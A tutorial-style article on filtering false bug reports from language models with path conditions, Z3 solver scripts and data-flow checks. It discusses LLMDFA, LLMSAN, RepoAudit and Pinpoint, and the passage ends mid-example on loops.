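# Checking LLM-generated claims with satisfiability solvers: what can be filtered and what cannot

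## What a path condition is and what a solver can say about it

Large language models now search code for bugs, and some of the bugs they report do not exist. A satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, can catch some of these false reports. This works when a report claims that a value arises at one point in the program and causes harm at another after execution follows a particular path of branches. Each branch on the path puts a condition on the program's input. A tool combines these conditions into one formula, called the path condition, and passes it to the solver. If no input satisfies the formula, execution cannot take that path and the bug cannot happen there.

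The following C fragment reads a number, reserves a buffer of that size and writes a character into it. Assume that `new_buffer` either returns a usable buffer or ends the program.

```
1  int n = read_number();
2  char *buf = NULL;
3  if (n > 0)
4      buf = new_buffer(n);
5  if (n > 8)
6      buf[0] = 'A';
```

Suppose a language model reviews it and produces this (invented) report:

> Line 6 can write through a null pointer. `buf` starts as NULL and receives a buffer only when `n` is positive. For zero or negative input, line 4 never runs, `buf` is still NULL, and the write on line 6 crashes the program. Anyone who controls the input can trigger the crash.

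The report is correct that `buf` starts as NULL and stays NULL when `n` is zero or negative. But line 6 runs only when `n` exceeds 8, and no number is both at most 0 and greater than 8, so the report is false. *LLMDFA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real case of the same mistake, in which gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 reported a division by zero on a line that a guard protects.

A *finding* is a claim that a particular fault exists. It can come from a language model or from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. A finding is a *false alarm* if the fault cannot occur.

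### Paths and their conditions

Wang and colleagues base their definitions on the control-flow graph. Its nodes are the program's statements, and an arrow leads from one statement to another if the second can execute immediately after the first. Each arrow is labelled with the condition under which execution follows it. In the fragment, the arrow from line 3 to line 4 is labelled n > 0, and the one from line 3 to line 5 is labelled ¬(n > 0), where ¬ means "not". The arrow from line 5 to line 6 is labelled n > 8. If only one statement can come next, as with line 2 after line 1, the condition is "true".

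A path is a sequence of statements s₁, s₂, …, sₖ that follows the arrows. Write E(s, s′) for the condition on the arrow from s to s′. The *path condition* is then the conjunction of all the conditions along the way, with ∧ for "and":

ψ(path) = E(s₁, s₂) ∧ E(s₂, s₃) ∧ … ∧ E(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

The fragment has four paths on paper and three in practice.

| Path (line numbers) | Path condition | An input that takes it |
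|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | n > 0 ∧ n > 8 | n = 9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, end | n > 0 ∧ ¬(n > 8) | n = 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, end | ¬(n > 0) ∧ ¬(n > 8) | n = 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | ¬(n > 0) ∧ n > 8 | none |

The invented report needs the path in the last row.

A *source* is the place where a dangerous value arises, and a *sink* is the place where it does harm. Here the source is the NULL on line 2 and the sink is the write through `buf` on line 6. Sources and sinks depend on the kind of bug. For leaks, the sources are secrets and the sinks are outgoing messages. A *data-flow fact* states that a value at one program point can affect a value at another. This relation is too weak for some bugs. When Wang and colleagues look for divisions by zero, they require the value at the sink to equal the value at the source, because a zero is harmless as a divisor once the program has added one to it.

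If one ignores the branch conditions, the fragment has a data-flow fact from line 2 to line 6, because nothing on the route 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 overwrites `buf`. An analysis that stops here is path-insensitive and raises the same false alarm as the invented report. A path-sensitive analysis also checks whether any input satisfies the path condition.

### What goes into a solver and what comes out

SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers do this checking. De Moura and Bjørner (2008), in *Z3*, describe the SMT problem as deciding logical formulas with respect to background theories such as arithmetic, bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) and arrays. Pure logic has no rules for numbers, so it allows n > 8 to be true while n > 0 is false. De Moura and Bjørner explain in *Satisfiability modulo theories* that capturing what such formulas mean requires a supporting theory of arithmetic.

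The user declares each unknown with its type and lists formulas that must all hold at once. Most solvers accept a common input language defined by the SMT-LIB standard (2026). The solver returns one of three answers, and the *Solver Class Reference* for Z3's Python interface has a small example of each.

For an integer x, the conditions x > 0 and x < 2 are *satisfiable*, so the solver returns `sat`. It can also return a solution, here x = 1. Logicians call such a solution a "model", which has nothing to do with language models.

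After the user adds x < 1, the answer is `unsat`, short for unsatisfiable. This result covers every integer, which no amount of testing could do. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the manual of another solver, cvc5, describes two kinds of evidence that a solver may provide for this answer. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the formulas that already contradict one another. A proof is a step-by-step derivation of the contradiction, which a separate program can check without relying on the solver. For the invented bug report, the core would be ¬(n > 0) and n > 8, so a reviewer could see which two tests contradict each other.

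For x = 2ˣ, Z3 returns `unknown` and reports that its arithmetic is incomplete. The equation has no solution in ordinary arithmetic, since 2ˣ is always larger than x, but the solver did not prove this. According to cvc5, a solver returns `unknown` when its procedure does not cover the whole class of problems or when it runs out of a resource such as time.

An answer of "unknown" therefore reflects the solver's limits and gives no information about whether the formula is satisfiable. For example, Bjorner's *update python doc tests* changed the answer listed in Z3's documentation for 2ˣ = 4 from `unknown` to `sat`, though the equation had the solution x = 2 all along. Better solvers will return "unknown" less often but cannot eliminate it. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a chapter of the guide to Z3, points out that no procedure can settle every formula in which integer unknowns multiply each other.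 When the solver returns "unknown", the only safe choice for a filter is to keep the finding.

### From symbolic execution to bug finders

The path condition dates from King (1976), *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, which proposed running a program on symbols in place of numbers. The input becomes an unknown, say α, and variables may hold formulas such as α + 3. The path condition starts as "true". At each IF statement, the system expresses the test as a formula q over the input symbols and checks whether the path condition implies q or implies ¬q. If it implies one of them, all inputs that have followed this path take the same branch, and execution continues. If it implies neither, execution forks into two copies, one of which adds q to its path condition while the other adds ¬q.

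In the fragment above, execution forks at line 3. The copy with α ≤ 0 does not fork again at line 5 because α ≤ 0 implies that α > 8 is false, so execution never follows the path in the bug report.

In King's scheme the path condition contains only input symbols, never program variables. This matters because a variable's value can change between tests. If the line `n = n + 20` were inserted between lines 4 and 5, the two tests would look the same, but the `n` in line 5 would stand for α + 20. The condition for reaching line 6 without a buffer would become ¬(α > 0) ∧ α + 20 > 8. The input 0 satisfies this condition, so the invented report would then be correct.

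King and his colleagues at IBM had been building such a system, EFFIGY, since 1973. It ran programs in a small language that had only integers and arrays of integers as data. When both branches were possible, the user could choose one by typing "go true" or "go false". King acknowledged the gap between EFFIGY and the ideal he described. The ideal assumes integers of any size, so additions never overflow. Most programs have infinitely many paths. Deciding which way an IF statement can go requires theorem proving that he called "mechanically impossible", even for modest languages.

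The change came in theorem proving. It remains impossible in general, but solvers became good at many of the formulas that real programs produce. Course slides from the University of Washington list a second system from 1976, by Lori Clarke, but date practical symbolic execution only from 2005 and list SMT solvers first among its ingredients.

Static analysers also use path conditions and solvers. One of them, *Pinpoint* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), records how values depend on one another in each function. It then follows these dependences from source to sink, for instance from the statement that frees memory to a later use of that memory. It passes the combined path condition to an SMT solver only for the complete route. Pinpoint checked programs such as the database MySQL, about two million lines, within an hour and a half.

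Part of that speed comes from delaying calls to the solver. While Pinpoint analyses single functions, it uses a much faster check that looks only for obvious contradictions, in which a condition a appears together with ¬a. Shi and colleagues observed that more than 90 per cent of the unsatisfiable conditions were of this sort. The condition in the invented report is harder to rule out because its two tests are different expressions, and it takes arithmetic to see that they exclude each other.

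### One run to confirm, every run to dismiss

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single feasible execution is enough to confirm a bug, whereas filtering out a warning means asserting that no execution can trigger the error. Anyone who doubts a confirmed bug can run the program on the witness, a concrete input that causes the fault, but a dismissal provides no such input to test.

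A persuasive explanation is a poor basis for judging whether code is safe. Li and colleagues describe an audio driver for Android phones in which a check rejects values above 16 just before a loop writes to an array of 16 elements. The check is inadequate because the value is a 64-bit number that can be negative. For example, −(2³² − 17) passes the check, becomes 17 when the program stores it in 32 bits, and sends the loop past the end of the array. The code still looks safe. An earlier filter based on a language model dismissed the warning, and human reviewers also missed the bug.

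A solver's "unsatisfiable" is much better than an explanation, but it covers only one path condition. That is enough in the C fragment, because only one path could carry the NULL from line 2 to line 6. When several paths connect source and sink, the filter has to rule out each of them, and a loop can make their number infinite. The result also doesn't rule out NULLs from other sources. If `new_buffer` returned NULL when memory ran out, as C's standard allocation function does, the write on line 6 could crash for n = 9, on the path through line 4. The model's report would still be false as written, even though the line contained a bug.

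More basically, the filter depends on how the program was translated into the formula that the solver checks. Let R be the set of inputs that actually drive the program along the path, and let S be the set of inputs that satisfy the formula. The solver checks whether S is empty. If S contains all of R, then an empty S means an empty R, and the filter may discard the finding. Such a formula is called an *over-approximation* because it allows every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If S might leave out part of R, an empty S does not prove that R is empty.

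Two small changes to the fragment show both cases. In the first, line 3 becomes `if (ready(n))`, and the tool cannot see the code of `ready`. A cautious translation replaces the call with an unknown truth value r. The path condition becomes ¬r ∧ n > 8, and the solver returns a solution with r false and n = 9. If `ready` returns true for every positive number, no run can take this path, so a false alarm stays on the list and wastes somebody's time.

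If line 3 is restored and line 5 is changed to `if (n < 8)`, the bug is real this time, because the input 0 skips the buffer and reaches the write. Suppose the translation adds n ≥ 1 on the plausible assumption that buffer sizes are positive. The solver then correctly finds that ¬(n > 0) ∧ n < 8 ∧ n ≥ 1 has no solution, and the filter throws out a real bug. This error is called a *discarded bug*.

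Li and colleagues rely on the same distinction in their own filter. It examines a piece of kernel code inside an *analysis harness*, a small program that sets up the inputs and state the code needs. The harness may start partway through the code and skip checks that earlier functions perform on the input. The analysis then covers inputs that the real kernel would reject, which can leave a false alarm in place but cannot hide a bug. An over-approximation that is too loose is safe but useless as a filter, because a formula that allows everything discards no findings. Wang and colleagues, who list inaccurate path conditions among the limitations of their system, suggest over-approximating certain common patterns of condition, in the hope of removing impossible paths without losing many bugs.

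"Satisfiable" is the weaker answer. It shows that the formula has a solution, but the solution with r false and n = 9 might not correspond to any run of the program. Someone can check by running the program on the proposed input, and if nothing goes wrong, the formula allows too much. When a formula allows too little, the solver can wrongly return "unsatisfiable", and that result looks exactly like a correct one.

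### Counting the mistakes

*Precision* and *recall* are two standard measures of how well a bug finder or filter works. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real bugs. Recall is the share of real bugs that the tool reports or, for a filter, keeps.

That usage treats bugs as the "positives", as Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do. Because a filter's task is to recognise false alarms, a paper may just as reasonably call those the positives, which swaps "positive" and "negative" in every label. In an invented example, a filter receives 100 findings, 20 of them real bugs. It discards 60 of the 80 false alarms and, by mistake, 2 of the bugs, leaving 38 findings, of which 18 are bugs.

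| | Bugs count as positives | False alarms count as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18 of 38 = 47% | 60 of 62 = 97% |
| Recall | 18 of 20 = 90% | 60 of 80 = 75% |
| Name for the 2 discarded bugs | false negatives | false positives |
| Name for the 20 false alarms kept | false positives | false negatives |

A reader who meets "97 per cent precision" in an abstract should find out which column it belongs to.

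"False positive rate" can mean different things even when the labels are fixed. Li and colleagues divide the number of false alarms kept by the total number of false alarms, which for the invented filter gives 20 of 80, or 25 per cent. Papers on bug finders often use the same phrase for the share of a tool's reports that are false, here 20 of 38, or 53 per cent. The 14.3 to 23.6 per cent that Shi and colleagues report for Pinpoint therefore can't be compared with another tool's figure without checking both denominators.

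Overall accuracy, the share of all findings that the filter handles correctly, is an even worse guide. The invented filter gets 78 of 100 findings right, while a filter that discards every finding gets 80. Discarding every warning would also score 80 per cent on Li and colleagues' test set, which has 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms.

Recall also depends on which bugs are counted. Wang and colleagues measure it against all the known bugs in a collection of test programs, including 1,850 divisions by zero. Li and colleagues measure it against the 40 bugs among the warnings that their filter received, so the filter's recall excludes bugs that no detector reported.

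## Breaking a reported bug into parts and checking its data flow

A solver cannot work from a report written in prose, so the first step is to rewrite the finding as a record with five entries: the source, the sink, the chain of data-flow facts between them, the execution path, and the error condition, which must be true at the sink for the fault to occur. In the record for the invented report about the C fragment, `buf@2` means the value of `buf` at line 2.

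| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | the NULL that line 2 assigns to `buf` |
| Sink | the write through `buf` on line 6 |
| Chain | `buf@2` → `buf@6` |
| Path | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Error condition | `buf` = NULL when line 6 runs |

The remark that anyone who controls the input can trigger the crash has no entry because the six lines don't show who controls the input.

In larger programs the chain often crosses from one function to another. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPOAUDIT*, describe a real bug in the open-source project sofa-pbrpc. A function named `field2json` sets the pointer `json` to NULL on its line 4 and, for some inputs, returns it on line 14. Its caller, `parse_msg`, stores the result in `field_json` on line 7 and follows the pointer on line 8, which crashes the program. The chain is:

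NULL@4 → json@4 → json@14 → field_json@7 → field_json@8

Each arrow is a separate claim about two places in the code. A tool can check the arrows one at a time, and the finding as written fails if any of them is wrong.

Memory leaks need a different error condition. The source is the statement that allocates the memory, and the condition is that no statement on the path frees it. If a model misses the flow of a NULL to its use, a real bug goes unreported, whereas missing the flow of allocated memory to the call that frees it causes a false alarm.

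### What a claim needs before a solver can judge it

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a yes-or-no question with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. It adds that an efficient procedure for answering the question should exist. For a bug report, this gives four requirements.

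1. A system with defined semantics. Something must fix what each statement does, as the definition of C does for `if (n > 8)`.
2. A property written as a predicate, which is true or false of any given run. "`buf` is NULL when line 6 runs" qualifies, and "the error handling is fragile" does not.
3. A stated set of allowed inputs and surroundings. In the fragment, `read_number` may return any integer and `new_buffer` never returns NULL.
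4. A question small enough to solve. One path through six lines is small enough, while "is this program safe?" usually is not.

Seshia and colleagues were writing about AI systems, which meet these requirements much less readily than ordinary code does.

The surroundings are easy to forget. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the operating system as an example of a device driver's surroundings, and explains that people write the surroundings down to make their assumptions explicit. One of RepoAudit's false alarms came from an unwritten assumption. A function returns NULL if it receives neither a name nor a known identifier. Its caller passes a name with an unknown identifier, then uses the result without checking for NULL. RepoAudit reported a crash, but the name is never missing because it comes from configuration data that a schema has already validated. Neither function contains any sign of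 this guarantee.

Size forces compromises too. RepoAudit follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss a bug with a longer chain.

Some reports don't contain the details needed to fill in the record. "Customers can see each other's invoices" might be a serious and accurate complaint, but it names no source, sink or path. Such a report should be checked another way, since failing to fit the record is not evidence that it is false. A reviewer can read the code, or a tool can try to trigger the fault. The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) has a coding agent build an exploit and, where possible, run it in a sandbox. The record still suits many kinds of bugs. Guo and colleagues judged that 19 of the 25 weaknesses on the 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses require reasoning about paths from a source to a sink.

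### Checks that need no solver

Once the record exists, ordinary software can do much of the work of checking it against the code, using almost no compute. A second language model could also judge whether the record looks right, but *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* warns that the report itself may bias such a judge, and that invented details are hard to spot without going back to the code.

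| Question | Where to look | A false finding that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the named line exist and contain the named value? | the source file | an invented location |
| Is the value a source or sink of the stated kind? | the syntax tree, which lays out the code's grammatical structure | Java's smallest integer, reported as a possible zero |
| Can the use run after the definition? | the control-flow graph | a value that supposedly flows from line 69 back to line 56 |
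| Does the value survive until the use? | the assignments along the path | a zero that the program has already replaced with a 2 |
| Does the call chain exist? | the call graph, which shows which functions call which | a null that supposedly passes between two functions, neither of which calls the other |

Wang and colleagues encountered the misread integer while testing LLMDFA. The backward flow and the missing call come from a 2024 companion paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Sanitizing Large Language Models in Bug Detection with Data-Flow*.

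A failed check does not always justify discarding the finding. Models miscount lines, so a filter should search the surrounding function for the named expression before concluding that the model invented the location. Many programs call functions through pointers, and a simple parser does not detect those calls, so in these programs a missing arrow in the call graph is weak evidence that no call exists. A filter can easily establish that a plain local variable was overwritten. For an array, this may depend on whether two index expressions are equal, in which case the filter should assume that the old value survives.

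The following code, simplified from a Java test program in Wang and colleagues' appendix, illustrates the checks. Assume that both `divideA` and `divideB` divide 100 by the number in the box.

```
1  int data = 2;
2  Box box = new Box();
3  box.value = data;
4  divideA(box);
5  data = 0;
6  box.value = data;
7  divideB(box);
```

A version of LLMDFA without worked examples in its prompts wrongly connected the zero on line 5 to the assignment on line 3. A finding based on this mistake would be that `divideA` divides by zero. Its source is the 0 on line 5, its sink is the divisor in `divideA`, and its chain starts with data@5 → data@3.

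Most of this record is accurate. Line 5 exists and contains a zero, `divideA` contains a division, and line 4 calls it. But the control-flow graph has no route from line 5 to line 3, so the first step in the chain is impossible. Tracing backwards from line 3 gives the same result, because only the assignment on line 1 can reach it, and that assigns 2.

The same seven lines also contain a real bug. The zero on line 5 reaches the box on line 6 and the division in `divideB` on line 7, and a record for that chain passes every check. If the model had written only that "a zero stored in `data` reaches a division through `box`", a filter could have matched this sentence to the impossible chain and rejected the real bug. It is therefore better to have the model fill in the record than to reconstruct one from its prose.

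The order check also has to use the control-flow graph instead of comparing line numbers. If a loop repeated lines 3 to 7, line 3 of the second iteration would run after line 5 of the first, and `divideA` would receive a zero.

### Recognising sources and sinks

LLMDFA has the model write a Python script to find sources or sinks, because asking the model about every line of a program would take many calls and produce some wrong answers. The prompt describes the sources or sinks and includes short example programs with their syntax trees. The script walks through a program's syntax tree and collects the matching values. For division by zero, the sink script finds every expression with the operator `/` or `%` and returns its second operand.

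LLMDFA runs the script on the example programs. If the script crashes, misses a value or returns a wrong one, LLMDFA sends the details back to the model to repair the script. LLMDFA accepts the script once the script makes no mistakes on the examples. The script then runs without the model and gives the same answer each time.

Wang and colleagues repeated this process 20 times for each type of source and sink. gpt-3.5 wrote a correct script for division sinks on the first attempt every time. For the sinks of cross-site scripting, a bug that lets outsiders run code in a web page, claude-3 never succeeded on the first attempt and needed 7.2 repairs on average. The finished scripts made no mistakes on the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial programs with labelled bugs.

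This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the forms of source and sink came from the suite's own comments. In a real project, a script recognises only the forms that its examples cover. This matters little for division sinks, because Java has few ways to divide, but zeros can come from many more places, including functions that the project's own developers wrote. A filter that discards every finding whose source is missing from its list will therefore discard real bugs. It can safely reject a source only on positive evidence, such as the value being a nonzero constant.

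### Following a value from function to function

A source and its sink may be far apart in the code, and a model is more likely to make mistakes when its prompt contains a lot of code. LLMDFA therefore examines one function at a time. It considers the places where a relevant value can start (a source, a parameter or the result of a call) and the places where it can end up (a sink, an argument to another call or the return value). For each pair, it asks the model whether the value at the start reaches the end. The prompt includes a few worked examples and some rules, such as that a variable keeps its value between two lines if nothing overwrites it. The pairs for which the model answers yes form the function's summary.

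The tool then joins the summaries. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the main function reads a number `x` that may be zero, copies it to `z` and passes `z` to a function `foo`. `foo` returns that argument unchanged, and the main function divides by the result. Tracing `x` to the division takes three facts: `x` reaches the argument of the call, the parameter of `foo` reaches its return value, and the result of the call reaches the divisor. The model can find each fact by looking at one function. A solver then checks the branch conditions along the joined path.

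With gpt-4, about 95 per cent of the facts in the summaries for divisions by zero were right, and the summaries contained about 98 per cent of the facts they should have. Results were worse on real Android malware, where LLMDFA with gpt-3.5 had a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 61 per cent, mostly because of wrong summaries. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. In one of the mistakes, the model was given a long function made up of `if` and `else if` branches and connected a value in one branch to a use in an earlier branch, although no single run of the function enters both. Checking the control-flow order would have exposed the error.

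This check is part of RepoAudit, an agent (a program that calls a language model repeatedly and decides what to examine next). Short hand-written patterns find the sources. The agent gives the model the function that contains a source and prompts it to trace the value along each feasible path. If the value leaves the function, the agent moves on to the caller or to the function that receives the value. A parser compares every reported fact with the control-flow order, and only facts that pass go into the agent's memory, so the agent can't use a backward flow as the starting point for work on other functions.

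Tracing values only through the functions they reach also saves money because it takes fewer prompts. Even when Guo and colleagues ran LLMDFA on just the functions along known buggy paths, it needed about 165 times as many prompts as RepoAudit.

Before RepoAudit reports a bug, it asks the language model whether the conditions in different functions contradict one another. The paper's abstract calls this checking "the satisfiability of path conditions", but the model does it rather than a solver, so the answer has none of the guarantees of a solver's `unsat`.

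### How many false alarms the checks remove

Guo and colleagues tested RepoAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines. RepoAudit checked for null-pointer errors, memory leaks and uses of memory after the program had freed it. It found 40 true bugs and raised 11 false alarms, a precision of 78 per cent, at an average cost of $2.54 per project. The 40 include all 21 bugs that earlier work had reported in these projects.

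Guo and colleagues then switched off both the control-flow-order check and the check for contradictory conditions. On these projects, false alarms rose from 11 to 38, while the number of true bugs stayed at 40. They attribute the increase mainly to branches and early exits that the model overlooked when it traced values, and partly to contradictory conditions. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports separate tests of the two checks, so how many false alarms each one removes is unknown.

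RepoAudit also found 185 bugs in nine further projects, with a precision of about 86 per cent. But 153 of those bugs were null-pointer errors in libuv or leaks in memcached. Outside these two clusters, little more than half of the reports were correct. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested RepoAudit with the same Claude model on recent C and C++ projects and found that about 93 per cent of the sampled warnings were false.

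LLMSAN, the system in the companion paper to LLMDFA, does give figures for individual checks. It asks a model to find bugs in a whole program and to state a data-flow path for each one, as a list of values and line numbers. Four checks follow, and a path has to pass all of them:

- The type check uses a parser to compare the grammatical form of the first and last values with those in the prompt's examples. A path that starts from a piece of text fails if all the example sources are numbers or function calls.
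- The order check uses a parser to test whether each line on the list can run before the next one.
- The functionality check asks the model whether the first value really can be, say, zero, and whether the last one is really used in a dangerous way. The model sees only the function that contains the value.
- The reachability check asks the model, for each neighbouring pair on the list, whether the value can get from one to the other.

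On 500 programs from the Juliet suite, LLMSAN with gpt-4 removed 78 per cent of the false paths and lost only two valid ones. Precision rose from 69 to 91 per cent. The next table shows how many false paths each check caught, for null-pointer errors in Juliet and for data leaks in the Android malware. The counts in each column add up to more than its total because many paths failed several checks.

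| Check | Run by | Null-pointer errors (46 false paths removed) | Android leaks (129 false paths removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | parser | 16 | 34 |
| Order | parser | 8 | 54 |
| Functionality | model | 32 | 51 |
| Reachability | model | 26 | 85 |

The two parser checks account for at most 24 of the 46 null-pointer paths, so at least 22 needed the model to judge what the code means. Those judgements are riskier than the parser checks. On the Android programs, LLMSAN lost only three valid paths, all rejected by the model-run checks with gemini-1.0. The type check can also discard real bugs if the prompt's examples leave out a legitimate form of source.

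Narrow questions worked much better than broad ones. When Wang and colleagues asked gpt-4 whether the paths it had reported for divisions by zero were valid, it rejected 20 of the 35 false ones but also 45 of the 76 valid ones. With LLMSAN's four checks, the same model and a parser removed 29 of the false paths and none of the valid ones. These results are also for 2024 models, and a current model might handle the broad question better.

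One false path that got past LLMSAN would have passed all the simple checks. In a short Java function, an `else` branch sets a variable to null, and a later line uses it. Both lines exist, the use comes after the assignment, nothing overwrites the null in between, and no call chain is involved. But the branch condition depends on a function that always returns true, so the `else` branch never runs. Only that condition rules the path out, and LLMSAN's prompts did not include the function's body.

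## Writing and solving the path condition

When the data flow in a finding holds up, a filter still has to find out whether any input satisfies the branch conditions on the path. Wang and colleagues illustrate this step of LLMDFA with a Java program that divides in three places, lightly adapted here:

```
 1  class Demo {
 2    static int foo(int n, int b) {
 3      if (Math.abs(b) > 1)
 4        System.out.println(n / b);
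 5      return b;
 6    }
 7    public static void main(String[] input) {
 8      int x;
 9      x = Integer.parseInt(input[0]);
10      int y = x * x + 1;
11      int z = x / y;
12      z = x;
13      y = foo(y, z);
14      System.out.println(x / y);
15    }
16  }
```

The source is `x` on line 9, a user-supplied value that may be zero. The sinks are the divisors on lines 4, 11 and 14, and only one of these divisions can fail.

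The division on line 4 uses `b`. Line 12 copies `x` to `z`, and line 13 passes `z` to `foo` as `b`, so `b` is zero whenever `x` is. But line 4 runs only if the absolute value of `b` exceeds 1. The following script, equivalent to LLMDFA's, asks Z3 whether both conditions can hold:

```
from z3 import *
b = Int('b')
s = Solver()
s.add(b == 0, Abs(b) > 1)
print(s.check())    # unsat
```

They cannot, because the absolute value of 0 is 0. GPT-3.5 overlooked this guard when it had to find the bugs without a solver.

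The divisor on line 11 is x² + 1. LLMDFA should not need the solver here, since for divisions by zero it follows only values equal to the source, and `y` is 1 when `x` is 0. An analyser that followed every value depending on `x` would have to ask:

```
x, y = Ints('x y')
s = Solver()
s.add(y == x*x + 1)
s.add(y == 0)
print(s.check())    # unsat
```

No square is negative, so the formula has no solution. This reasoning holds for Z3's `Int` type, which has no upper limit. A Java `int` has 32 bits and wraps around when a result is too large, so 50,000 × 50,000 comes out negative. The division is still safe in Java. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so x² + 1 leaves 1 or 2. Wrapping changes a number by a multiple of 2³², which is divisible by 4, so the remainder stays the same and the result cannot be 0.

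By line 14, `y` holds the value that `foo` returned. The formula therefore needs two unknowns for `y`, one for its value after line 10 and one for its value after line 13:

```
x, y1, y2, z, b = Ints('x y1 y2 z b')
s = Solver()
s.add(y1 == x*x + 1)      # line 10
s.add(y1 != 0)            # line 11 does not crash
s.add(z == x)             # line 12
s.add(b == z)             # the call on line 13
s.add(Not(Abs(b) > 1))    # line 3, condition false
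s.add(y2 == b)            # foo returns b
s.add(y2 == 0)            # error condition on line 14
print(s.check())          # sat
print(s.model()[x])       # 0
```

Anyone can confirm this answer by running the program with the argument 0. Line 11 computes 0 / 1, `foo` skips its division and returns 0, and line 14 divides by zero.

Another path to line 14 goes through line 4 of `foo`. Its condition contains both b = 0 and |b| > 1, so it has no solution. A filter that checked only that path would discard a real bug.

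### How LLMDFA gets its scripts, and how well they work

LLMDFA uses a parser to collect the branches along the path. It then prompts a language model with the path, the fact that the source value is 0, and, for each `if` statement, the condition and the branch taken. The prompt includes a skeleton script with the import, the `Solver()` line and the final `print`, so for line 4 the model only has to declare `b` and add the two conditions. If the script crashes, LLMDFA sends the error message back for repair, up to three times. It needs a new script for each source-sink pair.

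With gpt-3.5, about 75 per cent of the scripts for divisions by zero ran at the first attempt, and fewer than 1 per cent still failed after three repairs. When a script still fails, LLMDFA has the model judge the path itself. A cautious filter would keep the finding instead, because a script that fails to run doesn't show that the path is impossible. A script that runs can also encode the wrong condition.

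Wang and colleagues examined by hand the path check on 37 of the division programs, and measured the final bug reports on the whole Juliet collection. All figures in this table are percentages and refer to divisions by zero.

| | gpt-3.5 | gpt-4 | gemini-1.0 | claude-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted paths that were feasible | 82 | 90 | 80 | 86 |
| Feasible paths that LLMDFA accepted | 99 | 100 | 94 | 95 |
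| Precision of the final reports | 74 | 81 | 67 | 77 |
| Recall of the final reports | 92 | 96 | 74 | 83 |

The second row matters most for a filter, because rejecting a feasible path can discard a real bug. The path check rejected almost no feasible paths with the two GPT models, but 5 or 6 per cent of them with gemini-1.0 and claude-3.

Wang and colleagues also compared LLMDFA, using gpt-3.5, with two conventional analysers: Pinpoint, which takes its formulas from compiled code, and CodeFuseQuery, which ignores branch conditions. Each cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages. Command injection is a bug that lets outside input become part of an operating-system command.

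| | Division by zero | Cross-site scripting | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDFA | 74 / 92 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 78 |
| Pinpoint | 94 / 63 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 31 |
| CodeFuseQuery | 29 / 81 | 92 / 80 | 87 / 54 |

For divisions by zero, ignoring the branch conditions severely reduced precision, and Pinpoint's formulas filtered better than the ones gpt-3.5 wrote. Wang and colleagues attribute Pinpoint's low recall to missing support for particular sources, sinks and program features, so the low recall isn't evidence against Pinpoint's formulas.

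A more direct test of the solver compares LLMDFA with a variant that asks the language model whether each path is feasible. LLMDFA did better than this variant on divisions by zero but showed no clear advantage on cross-site scripting or command injection, because the test programs for those two bug types contain no infeasible paths that would lead to a false report. The perfect precision on those two types therefore cannot be used to judge LLMDFA's path check, which would have scored as well if it had accepted every path.

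### Who writes the formula and who solves it

Pinpoint uses conventional software both to write the path condition and to solve it. A compiler turns the source code into a simpler intermediate form, fixed rules translate each operation into logic, and a solver checks whether the resulting formula can be satisfied. The same code always produces the same formula, and once someone corrects a faulty rule, it stays corrected.

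The weakness of this approach is that it needs code that compiles. Wang and colleagues could not run Pinpoint on their Android malware because the apps depended on an outdated build tool. When Guo and colleagues tried Infer, Meta's static analyser, on their 15 test projects, two would not build and Infer crashed on five others. Some languages also lack suitable tools. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of two Python tools. CrossHair needs a type annotation on every input and treats types it cannot handle as integers or strings, while PyExSMT cannot handle classes, exceptions or calls to external functions.

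In LLMDFA, a language model writes a script that encodes the path condition, and Z3 solves it. This works on incomplete code, and the model can often encode the behavior of a library function such as `Math.abs` even if its source code is unavailable. A reviewer can also read the script. But the model doesn't follow a fixed rule when it translates the program into the script, so Z3 may correctly solve a condition that doesn't match the program.

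RepoAudit goes further and leaves out the solver. Guo and colleagues argue that turning paths into formulas takes a lot of work and is prone to failure, because a tool has to explore an enormous number of paths and describe operations that have no direct counterpart in logic. They say that human auditors skip irrelevant code and judge the rest by intuition, and that language models can do the same within a limited piece of code. In their example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignores a whole `switch` statement that has no effect on the null pointer being checked.

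This is a good argument against encoding a whole project, but a weaker one against encoding one reported path, because the tool then needs only a handful of conditions. Also, when a model skips something that did matter, its answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

### What strains a solver

Each independent `if` statement doubles the number of paths, so twenty in a row create 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. A tool can avoid writing a separate formula for each path by encoding both branches in one formula, for example with `y == If(c, 1, 2)`, but the solver then has to search through the combinations.

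Loops are worse, since each extra iteration creates another path. Consider this fragment, where `n` comes from the user:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < n) i = i + 2;
int r = 100 / (i - 7);
```

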